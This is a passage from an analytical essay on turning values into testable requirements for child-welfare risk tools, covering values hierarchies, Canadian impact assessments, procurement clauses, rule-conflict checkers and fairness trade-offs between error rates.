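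FREOPP, a think tank, disagrees with the critics. It argues that predictive tools strengthen professional judgement, and it links Allegheny's tool to a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, though other changes in the county could have contributed. A designer who believed that figure would weigh the harm of an investigation differently from one who believed Abdurahman, and neither could settle the disagreement by consulting the regulations.

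A rule can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with politics. English courts used to presume that computers worked properly. Nouws describes how this presumption protected the Post Office when its faulty software led to false accusations. A designer who took her idea of reliable evidence from that rule would have seen no reason to give people a way to challenge the software's figures.

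### Higher law and open disagreement

Someone who wants policy to bind designers can reply that agency rules are subject to constitutions and human rights law, and that a designer who finds a conflict should follow the higher law. A Dutch court did so in 2020 when it stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. But higher law rules out only some unjust policies. Under the American constitution, for example, a law that burdens one race more heavily than another doesn't violate equal protection unless lawmakers intended to discriminate. Much of what Abdurahman objects to could pass that test.

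Another reply is that designers may object to a policy openly but may not secretly write their objection into the code. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that policy may define a value wrongly, but they expect departures from it to fail without "a coordinated push for policy shifts". A designer can join that push by telling the agency that the rule is wrong, publishing her objection or turning down the work. Nouws would give each designer on a team the right to attach a personal opinion to the team's advice.

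Open change is slow, though, and the families with most to lose usually have the least influence over it. An agency's position can also reverse. In 2016 Gladys Carrión, then head of New York City's child welfare agency, said that predictive analytics "scares the hell out of me" and worried about civil liberties. She resigned that year after a child known to the agency was killed. In 2017, under a new commissioner, the agency began using a model to monitor families in preventive services, as the Social Science Research Council recounts. The agency's position had depended heavily on who was running it, so it was a weak guide to the institution's values for designers.

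The best defence of policy's authority is that people will go on disagreeing about when the state should enter a home, so they need a way to reach decisions that the losing side can accept for now and try to reverse later. Legislatures, unlike design teams, provide one. This defence answers the objection that an existing rule may be mistaken, because it doesn't require policy to be right, but it supports some rules more strongly than others. A statute that legislators debated in public has a much better claim to authority than a regulation that the agency wrote for itself, and the regulation has a better claim than an office habit. Rodriguez and colleagues' argument gives statutes and regulations the same authority.

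### Letting affected people define the values

The main rival view is that the people a tool affects should define its values. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) explains that fidelity to the institution may not be enough, because software can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm if the operator's values are out of line with the public's. One remedy he discusses is a citizens' assembly that drafts the principles an AI system must follow. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) adds that collecting many preferences isn't enough, and that affected communities should help define the criteria, disagreements should stay visible, and institutions should allow revision.

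There are good reasons for this view. The mother in the hotline case knows how a stranger opening the kitchen cupboards affects a seven-year-old, and no regulation records this. She also suffers the consequences if the score is wrong. Affected people may also question assumptions in a designer's brief. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a study with people affected by the system, examined what might come after such tools.

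But someone has to decide who speaks for the people affected. Parents under investigation may stay away from a meeting organised by the agency investigating them. Adults who grew up in foster care disagree about whether removal saved or damaged them. The boy is seven and may be too young to speak for himself. Children left in danger by next year's false negatives can't be invited, because nobody knows who they are. Whoever chooses the participants has a great deal of influence over the values that emerge.

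The participants will then disagree, and someone has to produce a design from their conflicting answers. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in public space, points out that differences between people's answers may reflect a real conflict of values, the categories and scales researchers used, or both. For example, a parent and a grandmother who give "safety" different ratings out of five may be thinking of different dangers.

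The agency can also ignore what it hears. New York City's agency had an external ethics board to advise on its predictive models. As far as Abdurahman could establish, the agency's leaders and technologists chose the type of model, its inputs and its purpose without consulting the board. The agency did not have to follow the board's advice, and the board did not have to publish it.

*The urban right to AI* bases legitimacy on both meaningful authority for citizens and real protection against discriminatory, punitive and extractive arrangements. A well-attended meeting can still vote for something discriminatory, so participation, like policy, needs outside limits.

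### Asking elected representatives

Nouws tries to connect design to both democracy and the rule of law. Democracy lets the public make the final decision about what a system is for. The rule of law requires officials to give reasons, lets people contest decisions and keeps any one group from holding too much power. In practice, elected politicians would set a system's goals and limits. A team from several professions would propose designs within them and explain the hard choices, which the politicians would then make.

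Following the philosopher John Dewey, Nouws defines the public as the people a design may affect, but gives the final say to representatives whom all voters elect. The people affected and the voters are nearly the same group for road repairs but very different groups for child welfare, since most voters will never meet an investigator and the children can't vote. Nouws acknowledges the old conflict between majority decisions and the protection of minorities, and leaves each country's institutions to balance the two.

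A small trial in a Dutch municipality suggests how this arrangement might work. A few councillors and officials were given the fictional task of designing a system to get an energy allowance to every eligible household. In an hour and a half, the councillors wrote and ranked four goals and four constraints, placing humane treatment above the system's main purpose. The officials found this strange because they hadn't heard the councillors' reasons, which included harm from earlier systems.

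The officials sketched two designs, one that paid households automatically and one that paid only those that applied, and recommended combining them. The choice determines whether a household that never applies gets any money. According to Nouws, the councillors didn't recognise how fundamental this choice was and asked for more ways for residents to get in touch. Neither group revised its work after seeing the other's, and one councillor didn't feel confident enough to decide.

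Nothing was at stake in the exercise, and only councillors and officials took part. Still, in one afternoon the councillors produced a ranking of aims, which many statutes lack. They liked this way of debating, and one suggested doing it more often. The trial also suggests that a ranking without reasons is of limited use to designers.

### When policy has a good claim

Designers have the most reason to follow existing policy when it limits what a tool may do. New York requires a child's consent before a trial discharge from care, so a tool must not arrange a trial discharge without that consent, whatever its designer thinks of teenagers' judgement. A designer needs a very strong reason to leave out such a restriction, such as that the restriction breaches higher law, and should be open about refusing to include it.

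Designers can also take definitions from a rule, but only if the rule settles the question they face. New York's conditions for placing a child in a group home do this fairly well, but the phrase "imminent risk" does not, particularly when the agency defining it may receive money for finding such risk. An accountable body should have made the rule in public and still be able to change it. The agency should also follow the rule in practice, or at least intend the tool to bring its practice into line.

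Finally, the people subject to the rule need a way to challenge both the rule and the tool's use of it. They can't if they don't know the tool exists, and the Social Science Research Council reports that New York City families are unaware that software turns their circumstances into risk scores. An agency that keeps its scoring secret can hardly cite its own policy as why everyone should accept the result.

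If a rule fails these conditions, that doesn't give the designer the authority to settle the question herself. She should take it to someone who has that authority and will answer in public, after hearing from the people affected. If nobody will answer, the agency hasn't decided what the tool is for and shouldn't be using it on families.

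## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

Even when designers have good reason to treat a principle as binding, it is usually too general to build from. A programmer can't work out from "protecting from exposure to harm" what the hotline screen should show, or how many safe families the agency may investigate. Somebody has to turn the principle into properties an auditor can check, which means making choices the principle leaves open.

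### The values hierarchy

Designers can lay these choices out in a values hierarchy, a method the philosopher Van de Poel first proposed in 2013. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes three levels, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can build the hierarchy downwards by deciding what a value requires in a particular setting, which Van de Poel calls specification. He distinguishes this from conceptualisation, which means clarifying the value itself. Both affect the design. For example, designers of a health app who take privacy to mean secrecy will collect as little data as possible, while those who take it to mean control will build a screen where patients choose who sees what. A principle from an institution's rules already clarifies the value to some extent, but designers still have to do most of the specification.

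A lower level of the hierarchy can't be deduced from the one above it. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) gives an example in which privacy is interpreted as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Informed consent then becomes a requirement that people explicitly opt in before the system processes their data. Someone else could accept the value and reject any of these steps. The hierarchy doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it shows which step is in dispute.

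Designers can also start from a requirement and ask what it is for. Suppose the hotline contract requires a score to appear within two seconds. The reason might be that the screener needs it while the teacher is still on the phone and can answer questions. If screeners look at scores only after hanging up, the county is paying for speed it doesn't need.

Van de Poel's example is housing for hens. Critics objected that battery cages neglected the birds' welfare. Researchers who study animal behaviour worked out what hens need, including enough space, a nest, a perch and somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and governments turned these needs into measurements. An older British regulation was based on 450 square centimetres per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The current legal minimum in a British cage is 750 square centimetres, of which 600 must be usable, according to the RSPCA, an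 animal welfare charity. An inspector can check either figure with a tape measure, but deciding whether 750 is enough requires a judgement about hens' welfare.

Van de Poel says that each norm derived from a value must be an appropriate response to that value, and that the norms together must be a sufficient response. For example, providing a perch is an appropriate response to a hen's welfare, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Each requirement derived from a norm should then be more specific than the norm about where it applies, what it aims at or what someone must do.

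These tests can also lead designers to question the whole project. The Delft Design for Values Institute (2018) reported that after van de Poel lectured on the hens, an audience member asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Designers who draw up a hierarchy for a hotline tool likewise assume that the tool will be built.

### A hierarchy for the hotline

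In this example, the value is child safety and the principle is "protecting from exposure to harm". A child can be harmed at home or by an investigation, so the norms have to cover both. Each requirement in the table below has a measure, a limit, a test and an owner, who is the official who has to act when the tool fails to meet the limit.

| Norm | Requirement | Measure and limit | Owner | Test |
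|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find children in serious danger | The tool flags most of them | At least 80% of the children whom reviewers judge to be in serious danger | Hotline director | Two outside reviewers read 1,000 random calls a year, with six months of later records but without the scores |
| Leave safe families alone | The tool flags few of them | At most 20% of the families whom reviewers judge to be safe | Hotline director | The same 1,000 calls |
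| Don't make a child tell the story twice | The screen shows any earlier interview about the same incident | 50 out of 50 test calls | Records manager | Staff enter 50 invented repeat calls into a copy of the system |
| Let screeners act on what the caller knows | Departing from a score is about as easy as following it | No extra signatures and at most one extra minute | Contract manager | An auditor times ten screeners doing both |

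The norm about repeated interviews comes almost directly from New York's rules, which require coordination to avoid duplicate interviews. The other norms need more interpretation, and the limits are invented. Rodriguez and colleagues quote no rule that contains the 80% or 20% figure, so someone with the authority to decide would have to set those figures and defend them in public.

The hotline director is responsible for both error limits because moving the cut-off changes both error rates. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the low cut-off found 8 of 10 endangered children and flagged 18 of 90 safe families, so it would barely pass. The high cut-off would fail because it found only 5 of the 10. If the county allowed the tool to flag at most 10% of safe families, neither cut-off would pass.

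The reviewers have to read calls that the tool didn't flag, since otherwise they wouldn't find the children it missed. They also need a large enough sample. Suppose one call in ten involves serious danger and the tool finds only 65% of those children. A random sample of 200 calls would contain about 20 endangered children, and the tool would still reach the 80% limit by luck about one time in eight. With 1,000 calls and about 100 endangered children, that would happen only about one time in a thousand. If serious danger were ten times rarer, the reviewers would need about ten times as many calls for the same confidence. A county that can't afford to review that many calls can't reliably test whether its tool meets the limit.

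Aizenberg and van den Hoven, following van de Poel, distinguish several ways a requirement can serve a higher aim. It can be a means to that aim, contribute to it as a goal, make it possible, or remove an obstacle to it. These distinctions help show how much passing a test does for the higher aim. Flagging endangered children contributes to protecting them, but only if someone then helps. Showing an earlier interview makes it possible to avoid a second one but does not ensure that. Making a score easy to override only removes an obstacle, and a screener who trusts the score too much may never override it.

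The four norms are appropriate but not sufficient for the whole principle. The county could meet every requirement in the table and still send investigators who frighten children. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) recommends that the lowest-level requirements concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so that outsiders can check whether it meets them. That works well for the flags and the screen. But a frightening visit is neither an input nor an output of the tool, so the county also needs requirements for how its staff use the tool.

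### How a measure can miss its value

A tool can meet its requirements without serving the value behind them. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives that conduct can promote to different degrees. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether meeting the requirements promotes the value, because an auditor who only checks compliance won't notice when it doesn't.

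Accuracy is a common example of a poor measure. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sector. One was building a model to predict car accidents for a regional police department. Very few of the 40 million records were crashes, so the model seemed to be 100% accurate. This impressed senior managers, but only one in five of the crashes the model predicted happened.

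The same thing can happen at a hotline, where a county that chose by accuracy could buy a tool that finds no children in danger. If 10 of 1,000 families have a child in danger, a tool that never flags anyone is right about 990 families, so it is 99% accurate. The tool with the low cut-off, which finds 8 of the 10 children and wrongly flags 198 safe families, is 80% accurate.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach described this problem more generally in a 2021 paper on measurement and fairness. People cannot observe qualities like danger, risk or fairness directly, so they infer them from what they can observe, always relying on assumptions that may be wrong. To examine those assumptions, Jacobs and Wallach borrow checks from the social sciences for reliability (whether repeated measurements give similar results) and validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure).

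In the hotline hierarchy, outside reviewers' judgements are the measure of serious danger. This measure is reliable if two reviewers who read the same call usually agree. Its validity is harder to establish. If reviewers look only for injuries, they will miss a boy who gets no dinner, and the measure will be too narrow. If their judgements are unrelated to later hospital records, one of the two is probably measuring something other than danger. Reviewers might also be reacting to poverty, which the county could check by giving them pairs of invented cases that differ only in the family's income.

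Using a measure can also change what it measures. Screeners who know that someone will review their notes may write less about the calls they turn away. The reviewers would then find fewer missed children, and the tool would seem to improve. Jacobs and Wallach count such consequences as part of validity, so the county should check whether notes get shorter after the reviews begin.

They apply the same reasoning to fairness. Two analysts who prefer different fairness formulas may disagree about what fairness is, and better data won't settle that disagreement.

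Standard measures of software quality have a related problem. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simpler interface can score well on usability and still exclude people if it leaves out information they need. A hotline screen that shows only a number might be quick to read but leave the screener unable to tell that the model has no data on the mother's night shifts.

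Despite these problems, setting a target early can protect other values. One contractor told Veale and colleagues about building a model for a police department to score gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime. The contractor and the department agreed on a target of around 75% accuracy before modelling began. The contractor then cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight, and argued that the target had helped to avoid giving up transparency for accuracy. Accuracy may have been the wrong measure, for the reason above, but a team that sets a target in advance can stop adding complexity once the model meets it.

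### Grading the New York guidelines

The table below grades the eight guidelines from Rodriguez and colleagues by whether an auditor could test a tool against them.

| Guideline, in brief | Grade | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the best outcome through safe relationships | Testable after more work | A list of the relationships that count and a way to tell whether they grew stronger |
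| Publish documents that everyone involved can understand | Testable | A list of all inputs and outputs, and a sample of parents and staff to answer questions about the documents |
| Value the quality of decisions and leave people better off | Testable after more work | A definition of "better off" and a fair comparison group |
| Treat rows of data as real people whose future depends on the present | Not testable | A different rule, such as a limit on how old a record may be |
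| Take measures of success from state and local policy | Testable | A reference from each measure to a provision |
| Examine results in the world before statistical strengths | Testable after more work | A pilot, a list of results and a date for measuring them |
| Restrain "type II errors" while protecting the vulnerable | Testable after more work | The name of the error and a limit for it |
| Prove that the output is the least harmful course | Testable after more work | The alternatives, a common scale of harm and a standard of proof |

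The guideline on published documents is the closest to a finished requirement. An auditor can compare the documents with the software's actual inputs, then ask twenty parents what a score of 17 means. The county still has to decide how many must answer correctly, because no document is clear to everyone.

A team can easily pass the test on policy and still choose a poor measure. New York's law includes both complete reporting and due process among its aims, so a developer could cite a real provision for almost any measure. An auditor could check the citation but not whether the developer had ignored a more relevant provision.

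The guideline on leaving people better off compares their lives before and after a decision, which is the wrong comparison. A child whose home is getting rapidly worse may be unhappier after moving to his grandmother's than he was a month earlier, but much safer than he would have been if he had stayed. A fair test would compare him with similar children for whom the agency decided differently. Even that test could only show that decisions help on average, whereas the guideline covers every decision.

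The guideline on rows of data fails as a testable requirement because it concerns how designers think. An auditor can't tell from a database whether its designers regarded the rows as real people. The guideline's other half, that the future should depend on the present, could become a ban on old records. But designers would have to choose the age limit themselves, and a model that learns from past cases will always use the past to some extent.

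### One guideline, two opposite tools

The guideline on "type II errors" has a more serious defect. Its meaning depends on the null hypothesis, which Rodriguez and colleagues don't state. A type II error is a failure to reject a null hypothesis that is false, and the null hypothesis is the claim that a tester keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough.

If the null hypothesis is "this child is safe", a type II error means continuing to treat an endangered child as safe. A developer who wants fewer of these errors will lower the cut-off. If the null hypothesis is "this child is in danger", a type II error means continuing to treat a safe child as endangered, and a developer who wants fewer of these errors will raise the cut-off. In the example of 100 calls, the first developer would choose the low cut-off and the second the high one, and both could claim to have followed the guideline.

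The study's discussion of Birth Match, the tool that flags newborns, suggests that the authors want fewer needless interventions. Their guideline on the burden of proof conflicts with that aim. If the state has to prove that it should intervene, the natural null hypothesis is that it has no grounds to, and a type II error is a failure to intervene when a child needs help. A developer who followed the two guidelines together would therefore flag more families.

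Replacing the statistical term with a description of the errors could fix this. "The tool must flag no more than 20% of safe families" can be read in only one way. A separate requirement would need to set the minimum share of endangered children the tool must flag, because a tool that flags nobody would meet the limit on safe families.

### Standards, assessments and contracts

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for turning values into requirements. A team studies how people will use a system, asks them which values matter, ranks the values and restates them as "ethical value requirements". It then derives requirements for the system and keeps a record of the steps. The standard covers the process and sets no limits for a particular product, so a team could follow it carefully and still choose a bad measure of danger.

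Canada's federal government bases departments' duties on a scored questionnaire, which they must complete and publish before launching software that makes or supports decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. Earning at least 80% of the points for precautions lowers the risk score by 15%. The final percentage determines which of four impact levels the system falls into, and higher levels bring more duties.

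Suppose a tool scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). If the department also earns 60 points for precautions, the tool's score drops by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool moves down to Level II. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision and the department's deputy head to approve the system at Level III, but required neither at Level II. A department could therefore have avoided two of the most important precautions by promising enough others. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current questionnaire keeps the 15% reduction, and the extent of human involvement still depends on the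 level.

Another weakness of the instructions is that departments must choose the option with the fewest points when they don't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, a department that hasn't looked into a problem therefore gets a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. A better rule would assign the highest risk score until someone finds the answer.

The Canadian system assigns responsibility well. It names a senior official for each tool, requires a second assessment before launch and reserves the government's right to test a supplier's software. It also covers expected performance, but the score sets no limit on how many people a tool may wrongly flag, so a department still has to set that limit itself.

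Agencies that buy their tools can put such limits in the contract. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer can turn an ethical principle into a requirement and then into a clause. Some clauses set a minimum that every supplier must meet, some help the buyer compare bids, and some set the tests a system must pass before launch. In the paper's example, a human operator can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

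For the hotline, the county could require an override from every bidder, have screeners compare how well the bidders' systems explain a score, and refuse to launch until the winner passes all 50 repeat-call tests. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a poor interface or time pressure can make an override unusable. The one-minute limit in the hotline table addresses this. Abbasi and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they leave practical testing to later work.

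Contract clauses also depend on the buyer's bargaining power. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, including services for children with special educational needs. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers don't always act on feedback in good time. A small county may have to buy jointly with others before a supplier will accept its terms.

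EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers how to put such oversight into practice. The AI Act adds duties on risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk tools, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it, but it doesn't bind the state and county agencies that run child protection.

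### How often public bodies complete this step

Weak evidence suggests that few public bodies turn their principles into testable requirements. Lyu and colleagues cite research which found that fewer than 1% of British public bodies had fully put responsible AI into practice. "Responsible AI" covers more than thirty principles under competing definitions, so a body could have good, testable limits for one tool and still fall outside the 1%. They also report that most local authorities rely on general project management instead of a dedicated ethical framework.

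*ADM impact assessment* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they implement meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. Such inconsistency is common when a rule requires "meaningful" involvement and nobody specifies how to measure it.

Outsiders can count Canada's assessments because departments must publish them. The immigration department had published seven by December 2023, according to its answer to a member of parliament's written question (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). Calculating a completion rate also requires knowing how many systems needed an assessment. The government has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems, compiled from the assessments and other sources, such as parliamentary answers. Comparing the register with the published assessments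 could show which systems lack a published assessment, if the register is complete. Veale and colleagues found in 2016 that central agencies' lists of such projects sometimes gave a poor picture of what was in use.

### When the tool writes text

A language model that summarises a case file needs different requirements from a risk score. There is no cut-off to set, and the model can make errors by leaving out, inventing or overemphasising details. A summary of the hotline call might include the boy's missed dinner and his mother sleeping all day but leave out her new night job, so it would mislead the screener even though every sentence was true.

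The county could require that summaries contain at least 95% of the facts that bear on a child's safety and nothing that isn't in the file. To test this, two experienced caseworkers would list the relevant facts in 100 old files, and an auditor would compare their lists with the model's summaries. The auditor should count omitted signs of danger and omitted signs of safety separately, because a model that mostly omits signs of safety will make families look more dangerous than they are, even if it meets the 95% requirement.

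Human review is also harder to specify. A screener can reject a score and keep her own view, but a worker who receives a draft decision usually edits it. Herrmann and colleagues note that people who use generative systems often only select or modify what the system suggests, so the system influences which options they consider. An agency can save the draft and the final version and count the changes, but a low count might mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them carefully. Planting errors in practice drafts would help the agency find out which. If workers catch only half of the planted errors, their approval of a real draft gives little assurance that the draft is correct.

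Writing the summary may also have been useful in itself. Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish the goal of an activity from the value of doing it. A university could automate course advice, for example, and lose the relationship between students and advisers. A caseworker who reads a file to summarise it learns about the family and may notice something she wouldn't have thought to ask a model about. An agency could require her to read the whole file before any decision to remove a child, and check the access log to see whether she opened it.

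Rules for decision tools can apply even when a model doesn't make the decision. Canada's directive covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that support decisions. A model could therefore fall under the directive if it writes a summary that an official relies on to refuse a benefit.

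Suppliers also update language models, sometimes in ways that change how the models write. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that contracts require approval for updates and notice of changes in behaviour. The county should also repeat the test on the 100 files after each update, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

British councils are already using these models, often without such tests. Some use Microsoft Copilot to organise meeting notes and write other text. Lyu and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI in 2025. People they interviewed that summer also described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, although government guidance had told civil servants never to enter personal data into such tools. One interviewee estimated that the number of ChatGPT users at a council was growing by well over a thousand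 a month.

When council staff use a model unofficially, there is no contract, nobody is responsible for its use, and there is no record of which version wrote which text. A council could start by offering staff an approved tool and asking them to mark any text that a model helped to write. Until it does, managers can't check the model's summaries for missing facts, because they don't know which summaries came from a model.

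## Finding where requirements conflict

Each requirement for a tool can be clear and testable even when the whole set is impossible to meet. Suppose one hotline rule requires investigators to interview a child within a day of a high score, and another forbids them to do so within a week of a police interview. If a child gets a high score the day after a police interview, staff have to break one of the rules. This is a logical conflict, in which rules demand incompatible actions in the same situation. In a mathematical conflict, requirements call for values of linked quantities, such as error rates, that can't all hold at once. A practical conflict exists only because the agency doesn't have enough of something, such as staff, data or time.

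What an agency should do next depends on the kind of conflict. It can remove a logical conflict by rewriting a rule, but rewriting won't change a mathematical limit. If it mistakes a staff shortage for a mathematical limit, it may give up a value it could have kept.

### Writing rules that software can check

Software can search for logical conflicts if people write the rules in a fixed form. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for deriving such rules for robots. These are called SLEEC rules because they draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A basic rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", often with a deadline, and "unless" introduces an exception. For example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it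 should refuse and explain why. Under a further exception, it should open them anyway if the user is highly distressed.

In ordinary English, "visit the family unless the police have visited" doesn't settle whether the agency may still visit after the police have. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, avoid this gap by adding "in which case". They read "A unless B, in which case C" as two statements: if B is false, do A, and if B is true, do C. In symbols:

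(¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

The two hotline rules might look like this:

- **Rule 1:** when HighScore then InterviewChild within 24 hours
- **Rule 2:** when PoliceInterview then not InterviewChild within 7 days

If the police interview the boy on Monday and the teacher's call gets a high score on Tuesday, Rule 1 requires an interview by Wednesday and Rule 2 forbids one until the following Monday. An "unless" clause can fix this:

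- **Rule 1, repaired:** when HighScore then InterviewChild within 24 hours unless recentPoliceInterview then ReadPoliceInterview within 24 hours

But this works for only one order of events. Suppose the call comes at nine and the police interview the boy at noon, before the investigator arrives. There was no recent police interview at nine, so Rule 1 still requires an interview that Rule 2 now forbids. Rule 2 needs an exception as well:

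- **Rule 2, repaired:** when PoliceInterview then not InterviewChild within 7 days unless agencyInterviewDue

The rules no longer conflict, but the boy may have to tell his story twice in one day. The county could also resolve the conflict by canceling its own interview and having the investigator read the police record instead.

### How a checker works

A checker considers possible histories. A history is a timed list of events, together with the facts that hold at each moment. Let L(R) be the set of histories that obey every rule in a rule set R. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define five problems. The hotline examples here are invented.

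| Problem | Definition | Hotline example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No history in L(R) triggers the rule | One rule requires a visit within a day of every high score, and another forbids it |
| Situational conflict | A history has broken no rule so far, but every way of continuing it breaks one | The police interviewed the boy the day before the call |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule adds no histories to L(R) | A rule requires an interview within 48 hours, and another already requires it within 24 |
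| Over-restriction | No history in L(R) includes something the system must be able to do | Every visit needs the parent's consent, so staff can't visit a child whose parent refuses |
| Insufficiency | Some history in L(R) includes something the rules should prevent | The boy gets a new bruise after the police interview, and nobody asks him about it for a week |

Their program translates the rules into logical formulas and has a solver search for a history that satisfies them. To test a rule for redundancy, it looks for a history that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If the solver proves that no such history exists, the rule is redundant, and the proof identifies the clauses responsible. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) presents another checker, based on a mathematical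 notation for timed sequences of actions. This checker compares rules in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined.

Overly restrictive rules can be dangerous. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home-care robot that must call for help when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree. An unconscious person can't agree, so under this rule the robot would never call an ambulance for them.

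### How well the checkers perform

Feng and colleagues tested their checker on rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot and a system that guides patients through emergency triage. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker then took less than a minute per system to find 20 situational conflicts and 8 redundant rules that they had missed. It also found 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 gaps in what the rules prevented. The rule writers judged all of these real problems but rejected 6 other reported gaps as false alarms.

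People probably missed the conflicts because each arose only in unusual circumstances. The rule writers also co-authored the study, though they didn't develop the checker. A bigger limitation is that nobody knew how many conflicts the rules contained, so the test couldn't measure what share of them the checker found.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) later showed that the checker had missed some conflicts. A checker treats "doorOpened" and "doorClosed" as unrelated names unless it is given a rule that a door can't be both. The study used a language model to suggest such links between terms in the same nine rule sets. Human experts accepted 53 of the model's 103 suggestions, and adding these exposed 6 more conflicts and 7 more redundancies.

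Missing links can also cause false alarms. In the hotline example, someone has to tell the checker that a police interview makes "recentPoliceInterview" true for seven days. Until then, the checker will keep reporting the conflict that the first repair removed.

Checking by hand gets much harder as rule sets grow. In the same study, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia and checked them without software. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. Among 3,896 rules from companies' guidelines, *SAGE* (2026) reports contradictions in 2.9% and gaps in 26.7%. An agency may therefore find that its rules are incomplete more often than they conflict.

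People also need to understand a checker's output. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to fix four faulty rules. Each group fixed two from the checker's raw output, and all four when a language model explained the problems and suggested repairs. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, found that all four practitioners they studied worked faster with clearer reports. Both studies measured how quickly people removed problems, but didn't test whether the resulting rules were good. Choosing a repair also means choosing which norm takes priority, and a team in a hurry may accept a model's repair without noticing that choice.

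None of these tests used a child welfare agency's regulations. Someone would have to translate phrases such as "imminent risk" into events and facts before a checker could process those regulations, and in doing so would decide much of what the rules leave open.

### Fairness requirements that can't all be met

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why the data supported both claims.

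Her result connects the base rate, p, with three other quantities. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of true cases that the tool misses, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of everyone else that it flags. In any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from just counting people. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

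Suppose the hotline screens 1,000 families in each of two groups. The base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, half the flags are correct and the tool misses 40% of the children in danger.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Children missed | 40 | 80 |
| Safe families | 900 | 800 |
| Safe families flagged | 60 | 120 |
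| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

A safe family in group B is more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation, even though the tool performs equally well for both groups on the other two measures.

The county could require a false positive rate of 6.7% in both groups, but something else would have to change. If half the flags still had to be correct, the tool could find only 53 of group B's 200 endangered children instead of 120. If it still had to find 120, 69% of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so a screener would have good reason to take a flag more seriously if the family was in group B. The county could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging 75 more safe families in group A, which would harm those families without helping anyone in group B.

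In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its high-risk ratings had been equally reliable for both, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

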